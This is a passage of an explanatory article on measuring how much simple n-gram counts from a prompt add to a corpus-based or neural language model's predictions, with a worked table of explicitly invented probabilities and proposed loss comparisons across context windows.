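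Magnusson and colleagues accurately call this training-free adaptation, but the information comes from a new corpus, not from the prompt. The smallest of these corpora, for mathematics, had 10.66 billion tokens. The method's table also leaves out contexts that occur fewer than four times, which would discard almost everything in a typical prompt. The researchers think much smaller corpora could also be useful, but the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work with counts from a single document.

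### Measuring what prompt counts add

The most direct way to separate the two sources is to start with a corpus model and measure how much prompt counts improve it:

gain from prompt counts = loss of corpus model − loss of corpus model with prompt counts

A simple version mixes the two predictions when the current context has appeared earlier in the prompt, and otherwise uses the corpus model alone. The next table uses invented corpus probabilities and gives prompt counts a weight of 0.2.

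| Next token | Corpus probability | Prompt probability | Mixture | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quell" after the second "Marta" | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.2001 | 7.60 |
| "to" after the second "Quell" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
| "upon" after a repeated "Once" | 0.99 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.002 |

The prompt counter predicts both the rare surname and the repeated "Once upon" correctly, but the surname produces a huge gain and "Once upon" almost none. Raw accuracy would count the two predictions equally. The misleading match causes a small loss, and such matches are common enough in ordinary text that the weight should be chosen carefully. A weight that depends on the length and number of matches would probably do better than a constant.

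The gain also depends on the corpus model. A weak one makes prompt counts look more valuable, because they get credit for phrases that a better corpus model would have predicted without them. If the corpus contains a copy of the test document, the gain nearly disappears. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues describe a search system that can handle petabytes of text, so size is becoming less of an obstacle. But outsiders can't count phrases in a training corpus that a company keeps private.

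The neural model itself, restricted to a short stretch of recent text, could replace the corpus model. It would keep its knowledge of the language because its weights don't change. An experimenter would measure the model's loss in three conditions: with the last 64 tokens, with those tokens plus counts from the text before them, and with the whole prompt. Suppose the losses are 3.2, 3.0 and 2.7 nats. Seeing the earlier text then lowers the model's loss by 0.5 nats, and simple counts can account for 0.2 of that. The other 0.3 could come from the topic, the style, facts in the earlier text or a better way of using repetition.

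If the short window is only a few tokens long, the model loses ordinary grammatical context, and the experiment would count recovering that context as in-context learning. Oskin's results also suggest keeping the token that marks the beginning of the text, since many heads use it as a sink and their output becomes noisy without one. Nguyen tested transformers with windows of one to seven tokens to detect overfitting, so the basic procedure is practical, but windows that short would be a poor choice here.

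Researchers can also mix prompt counts into the full model's predictions. If this lowers the loss on new documents, the model was not making full use of the repetition in the prompt. If the loss stays the same, either the model already uses that information or the mixture is too crude to add anything. Reporting results by token type would help, because an average over all tokens could hide a large improvement on rare names and identifiers.
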